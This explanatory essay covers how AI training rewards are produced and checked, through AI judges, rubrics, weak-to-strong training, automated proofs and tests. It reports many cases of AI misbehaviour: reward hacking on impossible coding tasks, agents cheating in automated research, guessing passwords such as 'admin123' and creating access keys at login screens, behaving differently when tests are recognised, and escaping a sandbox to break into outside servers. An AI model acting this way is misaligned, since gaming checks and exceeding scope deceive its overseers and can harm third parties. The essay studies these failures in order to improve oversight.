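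How much hope to place in these methods depends partly on how hard the problem is. *Transcript*, by the LessWrong contributor gustaf (2026), records a 90-minute debate from August 2026 between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could be disastrous. Yudkowsky expects that current human institutions, or any close to them, will be unable to align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Irving on its podcast, introduces him as a cofounder and the chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. He evidently regards the objections he helped write as problems to work on rather than reasons to give up.

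## Stretching a small number of trusted human judgements

Critiques and debate can make human judgements more accurate, but a person still has to make each one. A developer who can pay for a few thousand careful judgements needs a way to turn them into millions of scores. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* sorts rewards by how much fresh human input each new task requires.

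At level L0, people give input on every task, such as a comparison of two outputs or the correct answer. At L1, they put their standards into a reusable judge, such as a reward model or an AI judge with written criteria, which can then score any number of outputs. At L2, the reward comes from the model's own confidence, a stored reference answer, or the result of using the output, such as running a generated program. At L3, the system also generates its own tasks. At L4, the tasks, rewards and model develop together, while people set the goals and carry out audits. RLHF combines L0 and L1, because people compare outputs and a reward model then applies their standards to new ones.

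The levels rank rewards by human effort, which is a poor guide to accuracy. Running a program and using a model's confidence in its own answer are both at L2, but the first can give a far more reliable reward than an AI judge does, and the second a far less reliable one. Accuracy depends more on how much evidence for the reward comes from outside the model being trained.

Math-Shepherd, a method the survey describes, grades each step of a solution to a mathematics problem using only the known answer. The model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. If six out of eight do, the step scores 0.75. Nobody has to grade the steps, although these scores can be less accurate than human ones.

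### AI judges with written criteria

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model partly on the choices of an AI judge that followed a short list of written principles. The judge picks which of two answers better fits a principle, such as being less harmful, and its choices train a reward model just as human choices would. This lets people write a page of principles instead of giving tens of thousands of verdicts. However, a principle such as "prefer the more accurate report" helps little if the judge can't tell which report has the right battery price.

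A rubric is more specific. It lists what a good answer to a particular task must contain and gives each item a weight. An AI judge decides which criteria the output meets, and the score is

score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Suppose a transport economist writes a rubric for the bus report that gives 5 points for using a battery price from the right year, 4 for including replacement batteries, 3 for assuming the same mileage for both kinds of bus, and 1 for a one-page summary. A report that gets only the battery price wrong scores 8/13, or 0.62. If the economist had forgotten the first criterion, the same report would score 8/8, and training would not reward correcting the price.

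Rubrics work well when an expert has already specified what a correct answer must contain. In Google DeepMind's MKA test, experts almost never disagreed about criteria that stated the required values, and such criteria would also be easy for an AI judge to apply. But an expert has to write new criteria for each task, so developers increasingly let models draft them. According to the survey, some methods derive a rubric from an expert's reference answer, and others ask a model what distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. Baichuan-M2, a medical system, generates criteria for each conversation with a simulated patient. All of these methods still depend on human standards, but fewer people have checked the criteria that set the reward.

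AI judges are also biased towards longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers from their own model family. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, the best judge they tested, gave the same verdict only about two-thirds of the time when the order of the two answers was swapped. Developers can fix much of this position bias by showing each pair in both orders and counting a win only if the judge picks the same answer twice. Stranger weaknesses are harder to anticipate. For example, some AI judges have rewarded answers that consisted only of punctuation.

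Repeated judging helps if the errors are random. ZeroGUI, a system for training agents that operate computers, rewards an agent only if several judgements are unanimous, and hides the agent's claim of success from the judge. If a judge wrongly passes 20% of failures at random, requiring three unanimous passes reduces that to 0.8%, but it doesn't help if the judge passes the same failures every time.

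Using different judges doesn't necessarily solve this. The survey cites a 2026 study by Zhou, which found that policies trained against an AI judge with no reference answer can learn to make wrong answers more convincing without becoming more accurate. The same answers can fool judges from other model families. Convincing wrong answers also fooled human evaluators in the RLHF experiments on long passages.

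### Rewards from a model's own answers

If there is no answer key, a developer can treat the model's most common answer as correct. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers a question many times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model always gives one of two answers to a question and is right 60% of the time. The majority answer from 33 attempts is then right about 88% of the time, so training on that answer usually makes the model more accurate. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority answer is wrong about 88% of the time, and training usually makes the mistake more common.

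Now suppose the model faces 70 questions of the easier kind and 30 of the harder kind. At first, it gets an average of 54 right. If training makes it always give whichever answer was most common at the start, it gets 70 right, and the average reward rises to its maximum of 1. But it now always gets the other 30 wrong, where it used to be right 40% of the time, and the developer no longer sees disagreement between its attempts that might serve as a warning.

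Prolonged training can make things even worse. A model that answers "7" to every question is perfectly self-consistent, and the survey describes models that collapsed into template answers while their reward stayed high.

Other methods reward the model's confidence in its own answers. One scores an answer by the sum of the log-probabilities the model gave to its tokens. Every token adds a negative number, so this also favours short answers. Rewarding confidence helps only if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and tends to be more confident when it is right. Even then, models often improve at first and later become overconfident.

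Early gains are weak evidence that such a reward measures correctness. In some settings even random rewards have improved a model's performance, apparently by bringing out abilities it already had. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) suggests that how long the reward keeps rising is a better sign. It tested several families of models with little data, noisy rewards, or rewards the models produced themselves. In models that learned something general, reward and performance on other tasks rose together for a long time, while models whose reward quickly reached its maximum had mostly memorised. Models also did better if their written reasoning supported their final answers before this training. A small Llama model that had failed in all three settings succeeded in them after further training on text from the field and then on worked reasoning.

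Developers can also ask a model the same question in different words and compare its answers. This exposes mistakes that depend on the wording, but a model that learned an out-of-date battery price will probably repeat it each time. In one system, an AI judge trained only on its own majority votes eventually marked every output as correct. Its developers limited this drift by testing the judge on questions whose answers a program could check.

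### Correcting a judge with a trusted sample

A sample of outputs whose quality is known can also show how often a judge is wrong, and the developer can adjust the reward accordingly. Suppose an AI judge passes good work with probability b and bad work with probability a. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. Good work then earns b on average and bad work earns a, when they should earn 1 and 0. This formula corrects both:

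corrected reward = (verdict − a) / (b − a)

If the judge passes good work with probability b = 0.9 and bad work with probability a = 0.2, a pass counts as 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and a fail as −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. Good work then scores 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 on average, and bad work scores 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. The correction is right only on average, and it amplifies noise when the judge is poor. For example, with b = 0.55 and a = 0.45, a pass counts as 5.5 and a fail as −4.5.

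Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied this to agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. An AI judge decided from the instruction and the final screenshot whether the agent had completed the task. The researchers wrote 7,560 tasks and set aside a third of them to measure the judge's two error rates on each operating system. They trained a separate agent for each system and tested the agents on three public benchmarks.

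| Benchmark | Before training | Uncorrected reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The judge was clearly useful even without correction, but it is less clear why correcting it helped. With one fixed pair of error rates, the formula only shifts and stretches the reward, so an agent that succeeds more often gets a higher average reward with or without the correction. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such changes shouldn't matter to their kind of algorithm in expectation, though they can affect how stable training is. The improvement may therefore have come from more stable training. GRPO would cancel the correction, because it normalizes the rewards within each group.

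The correction matters more if the judge's error rates depend on something the policy can change. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good bus reports, 10% of bad ones in plain prose and 50% of bad ones in confident prose. A developer who measures the two styles separately can give bad reports in either style an average reward of 0. A developer who pools them and uses a = 0.3 will give bad reports an average reward of 0.33 if they sound confident and −0.33 if they don't, so the policy would still learn to sound confident. To prevent this, the developer has to know which features mislead the judge and have enough trusted judgements for each.

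Error rates can also shift during training. If the policy learns to make failures look finished, *a* might rise from 0.2 to 0.6. A formula that still used 0.2 would then give bad work an average of (0.6 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.57 instead of 0. Sumyk and Kosovan name this as a limitation, since an improving agent reaches screens that the calibration tasks didn't cover. The RLHF experiments on long passages measured such a shift in human evaluators, who accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained.

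The developer can remeasure the rates on the current policy's outputs. Estimating an a of 0.2 to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 outputs known to be bad, which is feasible if experts can recognise them. The random audits described earlier don't assume that error rates are stable, because evaluators keep scoring new outputs throughout training, but these audits make the reward noisier.

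A developer with few trusted judgements should use most of them to look for false passes, where the judge accepts bad work. If a judge accepts a recognisable type of bad work, the policy can exploit that error, whereas rejecting good work mostly slows learning.

### Strong models with weak teachers

A strong model may also learn more from imperfect labels than the labels contain. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by training a strong model on the answers of a weaker one, which stood in for human supervisors. They called the effect they were looking for weak-to-strong generalisation. The usual measure is performance gap recovered (PGR):

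PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels, and "result" is its accuracy when trained on the teacher's labels. If these are 60%, 90% and 75%, the PGR is 0.5. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that a GPT-4-level model trained by a GPT-2-level teacher recovered a substantial part of the gap.

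The student can outperform its teacher because it doesn't learn all of the teacher's mistakes. It may already be able to do the task, so the labels mainly indicate which task to do. Mistakes with no pattern are hard to learn, and stopping training early leaves less time to learn them. But the student can learn mistakes that have a pattern, as the theorem on evaluation simulators shows.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out when a linear student trained on a weak teacher's labels beats the teacher. They split the teacher's error into a part the student can reproduce, which it inherits, and a part it can't, which it drops. The student beats the teacher if the dropped error is larger than the part of the truth that the student can't express. In one of their examples, the weak labels are identical in two worlds. In the first, the teacher's mean squared error is 3.25 and the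 student's is 4.25, so the student does worse than the teacher. In the second, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so it does better. A developer can tell which world they are in with some correct labels, but not with any amount of unlabelled data. The number of correct labels needed to choose between several teachers doesn't grow with the size of the student.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use trusted labels to train a small network that predicts from a teacher model's internal numbers whether its answer is right. They then train the student model only on the teacher's highest-scoring answers. On multiple-choice questions, the network learned from one test with known answers and selected the teacher's answers for five others.

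The largest student reached 87.1% accuracy when trained on filtered labels from a teacher that was right 52.6% of the time, compared with 87.0% when trained on correct answers. Filtered labels were significantly worse than correct ones in only two of eight teacher-student pairings. The method became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. That is a serious limitation if the trusted labels come from tasks people can judge and the target is a different type of task.

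These results also show that PGR can overstate how much a method helps. The largest student scored 79.4% before any training, which is already a PGR of 0.78. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised its score to 86.0%, a PGR of 0.97. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's score. On that scale, random weak labels recovered 87% of the possible gain and filtered labels recovered about 101%.

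### AI agents that look for better training methods

Anthropic had AI agents research weak-to-strong training in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues). A teacher model with half a billion parameters was used to train a student with four billion to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

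One of the agents' methods weighs the teacher's labels by their estimated reliability. It starts with the untrained student's estimate of which answer is better, then combines this with the teacher's choice, based on how often it estimates the teacher errs on that type of comparison. Suppose the student gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, and the teacher, which is right 60% of the time, picks B. The chance that A is better is then 0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or 61%, so the method favours A despite the teacher's choice. The method then trains the student on the combined labels, uses the student's new predictions to re-estimate the teacher's reliability, and recomputes the labels. With two such rounds, it reached a PGR of 0.78.

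The agents' methods transferred unevenly. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), reports that the best one achieved 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best achieved 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. When the researchers tried the witness method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, which could be due to chance. They suspect the cause was their simple way of asking the model for its preferences. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (August 2026), a later paper with the same title, is more encouraging about transfer. Its agents looked for ways to reduce failures such as deception, and their best method against deception still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

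The agents also cheated. On mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. On code, one ran the programs to see which were correct. The researchers caught and disqualified these cases.

The student never trained on correct labels, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR score, and computing that score requires the correct answers. The search therefore used a great deal of ground truth. On a task without known answers, the agents would have no score to improve, and developers would have to rely on methods found on other tasks. Anthropic hopes that methods that work across many fields could eventually train agents to evaluate fuzzier tasks.

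### From easy tasks to hard ones

A developer can train a model on reliable labels for easy tasks, rather than unreliable labels for hard ones, and hope that it also improves on the hard tasks. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are more sceptical. They rated the difficulty of questions in six datasets by which of several thousand language models had answered them correctly. They then sorted each dataset into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Models improved most on neighbouring levels, and less as the gap in difficulty grew. Training sometimes made a model worse than it had been before. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) got a different result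 with reinforcement learning. Models trained on the harder problems had the best average score on a test with equal numbers of problems from five difficulty levels.

The ten difficulty levels that Kordi and colleagues used measure what is hard for models, and they had little relation to human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. Evaluators need help with tasks that are hard for people to judge, but for a model, those tasks might be similar to ones that people judge well. The experiments suggest that it is risky to assume labels on easy tasks are enough, but they don't directly test how well models generalize from tasks people judge well to tasks they judge poorly.

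A change in the type of task may hinder generalization more than a change in difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems. Most training methods also improved results on larger problems presented in the same way. When the same procedure appeared in a different representation, results barely improved and some got worse, although a two-stage training programme helped considerably.

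### Progress on tasks nobody can grade

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects training on a growing range of tasks to overcome such limits. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that reinforcement learning was following the same path as earlier language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow set of texts and generalised poorly, but when GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet, it began to do things nobody had specifically taught it. He said developers had likewise started reinforcement learning with mathematics competitions, added code, and were moving on to many other tasks.

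Amodei said there was already "substantial generalization" from tasks that can be verified to ones that can't. He still had some doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel, though he was almost certain there was a reliable path there too. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, calls him mostly right but adds that models do worse on tasks unlike those they trained on.

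Bowkis and colleagues reply that apparent successes, such as good writing, come from tasks people can judge, so they are weak evidence about tasks people judge badly. They also point out that nobody can measure whether a skill has transferred to a task they can't grade. This objection would hold even if Amodei's prediction came true. A model trained on thousands of checkable forecasts might write excellent fifteen-year bus forecasts, but the transport department couldn't tell it from a model that had only learned to write convincing ones.

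*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) is a plan from Transluce, an organisation that studies the behaviour of AI models, to make more of the training checkable. It proposes training an AI system to predict the results of experiments on another model, with each experiment written as a computer program. One example tests for sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability when it recognises a test. The program gives the model 20 tasks with a label announcing a safety evaluation and the same 20 without it. An AI judge rates the skill of each answer from 0 to 10, and the program checks whether the average drops by more than 1.5 points with the label. The developer only has to run the program to get the correct answer for training, and people could also run it to check the finished system's predictions.

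Steinhardt writes that such training data can never be "wrong". That is true of what the program measures, but a person still has to decide whether a drop of 1.5 points on an AI judge's scale amounts to sandbagging. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same problem with existing honesty tests. A model could learn to predict the tests' results perfectly, but if the tests measure honesty poorly, so will its predictions. Transluce's plan may still be very useful, because many questions about a model's behaviour are only about what it does under specific conditions.

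Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to gain justified confidence in transfer. Researchers could develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict it, or they could get better at grading the hard tasks. In the meantime, they suggest practising on research problems whose solutions appeared after a model's training data ended. Developers could train the model on easier tasks, let it work on the research problems, and compare its conclusions with what researchers found.

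## Rewards from tests, proofs and real outcomes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on scores from automatic checks, so nobody has to judge its answers. Each task comes with a way to check attempts, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program. The model makes several attempts, the checker gives each one a 1 if it passes or a 0 if it fails, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely.

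### From a checker to a better model

If a model tries a competition problem eight times and two attempts reach the right answer, 204, the checker compares the final answer in each attempt with 204 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58.

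The algorithm applies an attempt's score to every token in it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* explains that a clipping rule keeps each update small. With a limit of 20%, the training objective stops increasing once a token in a correct attempt is 1.2 times as likely as before. The algorithm also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, as in RLHF.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, they get equal rewards and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time. Every token in a correct attempt also gets the same credit, so when bad reasoning ends in a lucky guess, training makes both more likely.

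*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was an early public demonstration of training with rewards that simple rules could compute. The researchers started with a model that had only learned to predict text. They rewarded it for giving a correct answer or writing a program that passed its tests, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to recheck its own steps, although nobody had shown it how. The researchers avoided a learned reward model in this experiment because the model being trained might exploit it. But the trained model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so the version meant for users also learned from worked examples and from reward models of human preferences.

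Developers now use the method on much longer tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes training in which models write software as agents or operate simulated computers by clicking and typing. METR (2026) judged the next version, Mythos 5.2, substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR relied mainly on a task based on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary.

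### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has the most reliable checkers. In Lean, someone writes a theorem in a formal language and the model writes a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier theorems. A human reader might have to skip steps in a long proof, but the kernel can check all of them, even if there are a million, given enough time. Nobody needs to understand the proof to know that it is valid. The kernel could have a bug, but people have written independent checkers, so a developer can run the same proof through more than one.

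To use Lean as a reward, the developer has to close a few loopholes. The model must not be able to change the theorem, or it could prove an easier one. The developer also has to reject proofs that contain `sorry`, which marks an unfinished step and which Lean accepts with a warning. The proof may use only approved axioms, because a model that could add its own could assume the theorem.

A checker like this can supply far more rewards than people can. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. At one minute per proof, a person would need more than 800 working years to check the generated proofs.

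By late 2026, AI systems were settling famous open problems this way. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns two numbers computed from a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast methods for computing the determinant of a large table, but the theorem states that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial in the table's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both proofs come with Lean versions.

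A day later OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. This proof also passed Lean's checks. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

Models can also translate proofs that people wrote long ago into a form a computer can check. This translation used to be the main obstacle to checking ordinary mathematics by computer, since it could take a specialist months or years. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents under one researcher produced in 11 days. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and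 Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof in 30 hours.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement says what people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem can be written like this, where ℕ stands for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on:

`theorem flt (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hn : 2 < n) : a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

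Without the condition that a is positive, the statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An extra condition can do more harm. If someone added that n is less than 2, no number would meet both conditions on n. Any claim about such an n would be trivially true, so Lean would accept a short proof that has nothing to do with Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's conventions can also surprise a reader. In ℕ, 3 − 5 and 1 / 0 both equal 0.

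A model that writes its own formal statements could earn rewards by making them too easy. People can usually prevent this by checking the statements, which takes much less work than refereeing a proof. For VP ≠ VNP, they have to check how the statement defines the permanent and counts operations, but Lean can check the argument. They also have to check each statement only once, even if the model makes many thousands of attempts to prove it.

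Some statements are much harder to compare with what people meant. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A checker can confirm that an object with certain properties exists, but not that those properties are the ones physicists expect of the theory. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026). The result is half of a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

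The committee also objected that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, November 2026). Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but it does not check whether the proof's ideas are correctly attributed.

A proof checker also doesn't measure importance. If every valid proof earned a reward of 1, a proof of VP ≠ VNP would earn as much as a proof that 17 × 23 = 391, and a model free to choose its own theorems would do best with easy ones. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), called the result the year's most important in computational complexity so far. Developers need expert opinions like this when they decide which theorems a model should try to prove.

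### Tests as incomplete specifications

A proof covers every case, whereas a test runs a program on one input. If a sorting function is tested on 20 lists, a function that just stores the 20 right answers passes every test. A program with an ordinary bug that makes it fail on 1% of inputs also has a 37% chance of passing 100 randomly chosen tests.

More tests catch more faults in code. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, expanded the tests for a popular set of programming problems about 80-fold. The models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%, and two open models overtook ChatGPT, which had beaten them on the original tests.

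More tests of the same kind can still miss a whole requirement. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, reports a trial of that model on 200 real tasks that involved fixing security holes. The model's code worked as intended in 59.8% of tasks but was secure in only 19.0%. So in at least two tasks out of five, the code would have earned full reward from the functional tests while leaving a security hole. Compagna's company sells security tools, but this example relies only on the two sets of tests, not on the company's ranking of models.

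Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. They prove that if any policy is allowed, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies as the true reward does and trivial ones that give every policy the same score. Any other test suite can therefore reward some change for the worse, though the theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to find it.

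The share of rewards that come from exploiting flawed tests depends heavily on how hard the task is. Suppose a model stumbles on a flaw in the tests once in 1,000 attempts. If it also solves the task honestly half the time, only 0.2% of its rewards come from the flaw. If it solves the task honestly only once in 10,000 attempts, 91% do, and if the task is impossible, all of them do. Training on such hard tasks mostly teaches the model to exploit the flaw.

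### How often models cheat

Impossible tasks are useful for measuring this, because any attempt that passes must have cheated. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests in 45% of impossible coding tasks by default. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the same figure for the older Opus 4.6. It also reports what happened when the prompt told models not to cheat:

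| Share of impossible tasks with cheating | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no special instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Operating a computer, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The instruction helped Mythos Preview much more than Opus 4.6, which cheated more often on the computer tasks after being told not to. These rates don't describe ordinary work, where most tasks have an honest solution.

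Anthropic's September system card reports how often models cheated during training. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, looked for attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials, and assessed whether those attempts earned a reward. On a large family of coding environments, rewarded cheating occurred in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common. The judge flagged them in 20% to 28% of episodes, depending on the model, on the environments that the recent models shared, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

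These figures are encouraging, since a failed attempt doesn't teach the model that cheating works. But they include only the cheating that the AI judge recognised. Even at a rate of 0.06%, a training run with a million such episodes would reward cheating about 600 times.

The simulated computers were much easier to exploit. Some tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password, so training rewarded it for guessing common ones such as "admin123", or in extreme cases for creating new access keys. Anthropic then tested models on login screens in environments that had not had this problem. Every production model tried to get past the login in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious hacks in about 20% of runs. Anthropic concludes that the habit spread from the flawed environments. That is plausible, but the test included no model without the habit for comparison.

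An audit found that about half of the computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or had weaknesses that a model could exploit. Anthropic removed them from future training runs until it could improve them. Its earlier checks missed the problem partly because it had tested new environments with older, less capable models, which couldn't find some of the hacks. Giving the weaker models much more computing time and better instructions let them find more of the hacks that stronger models later discovered. A developer can therefore repair many environments in advance, but a new model may still find flaws that earlier models missed.

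Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes cheating harder to measure. Snorkel AI (2026), which maintains a programming benchmark, found signs that Claude Fable 5 knew it was taking a benchmark in 49% of trials, compared with 16.7% for Opus 4.8 and 2% for GPT-5.5. This awareness tended to go with looking for ways to cheat, most often by searching for an existing solution.

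Fable 5.2, by contrast, may cheat less when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a planted shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. Across all of peralice's tasks of this kind, Fable 5.2 cheated only about 10% of the time, a third as often as the next best model. But it also exploited a weakness in an ordinary public benchmark task, and it sometimes misdescribed numbers in its own code. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds, a low cheating rate in a test the model can recognise is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

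### Learning from what happens in the world

Many tasks have no reference answer or test, but their results can eventually be observed. Silver and Sutton want future AI systems to learn mostly from such results. They argue that evaluators who score a plan before anyone carries it out can't reward a strategy whose value they don't see, so human judgement limits what the system can learn. For example, an agent asked to improve someone's fitness might instead learn from that person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. People would still report some results, such as whether a cake tasted good, and say whether they were satisfied, so that the system could adjust which measurements it tries to improve.

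The argument against judging plans in advance is strong where results are quick and easy to measure. A cook learns more from tasting a cake than from reading the recipe. But the measurements are proxies too. A low resting heart rate can be a sign of fitness, for example, but some medicines lower it without making a person fitter. The thumbs-up ratings behind the flattering GPT-4o update also came from users reacting to real answers. An agent that relies on the user's satisfaction to correct such mistakes again depends on what the user can notice.

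Many important results also arrive late. The transport department would need fifteen years to score its bus report fully, so a developer might base the reward on the first year's running costs instead. Electric buses tend to cost more to buy and less to run, and their batteries may need replacing after several years. This reward would favour electric buses in every city, so adding more cities wouldn't correct the bias.

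Even complete results can mislead if something other than the system's work caused them. Suppose two systems write equally good reports, and a new bus fleet stays within its budget in 70% of rich cities and 50% of poor ones, whichever report the city uses. If 80% of the first system's customers are rich cities, 66% of its customers' fleets will stay within budget. If only 20% of the second system's customers are rich, its rate will be 54%. The first system gets a higher reward because its customers are richer. This is called confounding, and the remedy is to assign reports to cities at random, as in a medical trial.

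Random assignment removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise. Suppose a better report saves a city $1 million on average, while costs vary between cities with a standard deviation of $10 million for unrelated reasons. Estimating the saving with a standard error of $500,000 takes 800 cities for each kind of report. A company comparing two web pages can get that many results in minutes, but hardly any transport consultant will ever see that many new bus fleets.

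Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't safely put an advanced AI system in situations where it could cause serious harm and watch whether it does. Physicists could recover from their mistaken belief in the aether because later experiments exposed it while doing little harm. A developer who wrongly concludes that a system is safe may discover the mistake only when the system causes harm.

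A narrow measure of success can also leave out harm to others. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. This was an evaluation, but if a developer trained a model on tasks like this and rewarded only retrieving the flag, a successful run would receive the same reward whether or not it harmed outsiders.

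### Tampering with the measurement

An AI system can also change the measurement instead of the thing being measured. Researchers saw simple versions of this long before language models. Around 1983, a rule in Eurisko, a program that invented its own problem-solving rules, got the highest possible score by claiming partial credit for other rules' results. GenProg, a program that repaired software by trial and error, was supposed to make another program's output match a file of correct outputs, but it passed the test by deleting the file.

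Recent models can do this after reasoning about how the scoring works. In 2025, when Palisade Research asked models to win at chess against a stronger program, some tried to delete or modify the opponent. In July 2026, two OpenAI models without their usual safeguards escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity benchmark. They then broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the solution to one of the benchmark's tasks.

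Developers can protect a software check by keeping it out of the model's reach. Eurisko's programmers moved part of its code to a section that the program's own rules couldn't modify. For a coding task, a developer can copy the finished program to a separate machine and run fresh tests there. Measurements of the world are harder to isolate. If an AI system managing a city's bus fleet is rewarded based on maintenance records, it may be able to influence the people who write them, or postpone repairs until after the accounts close.

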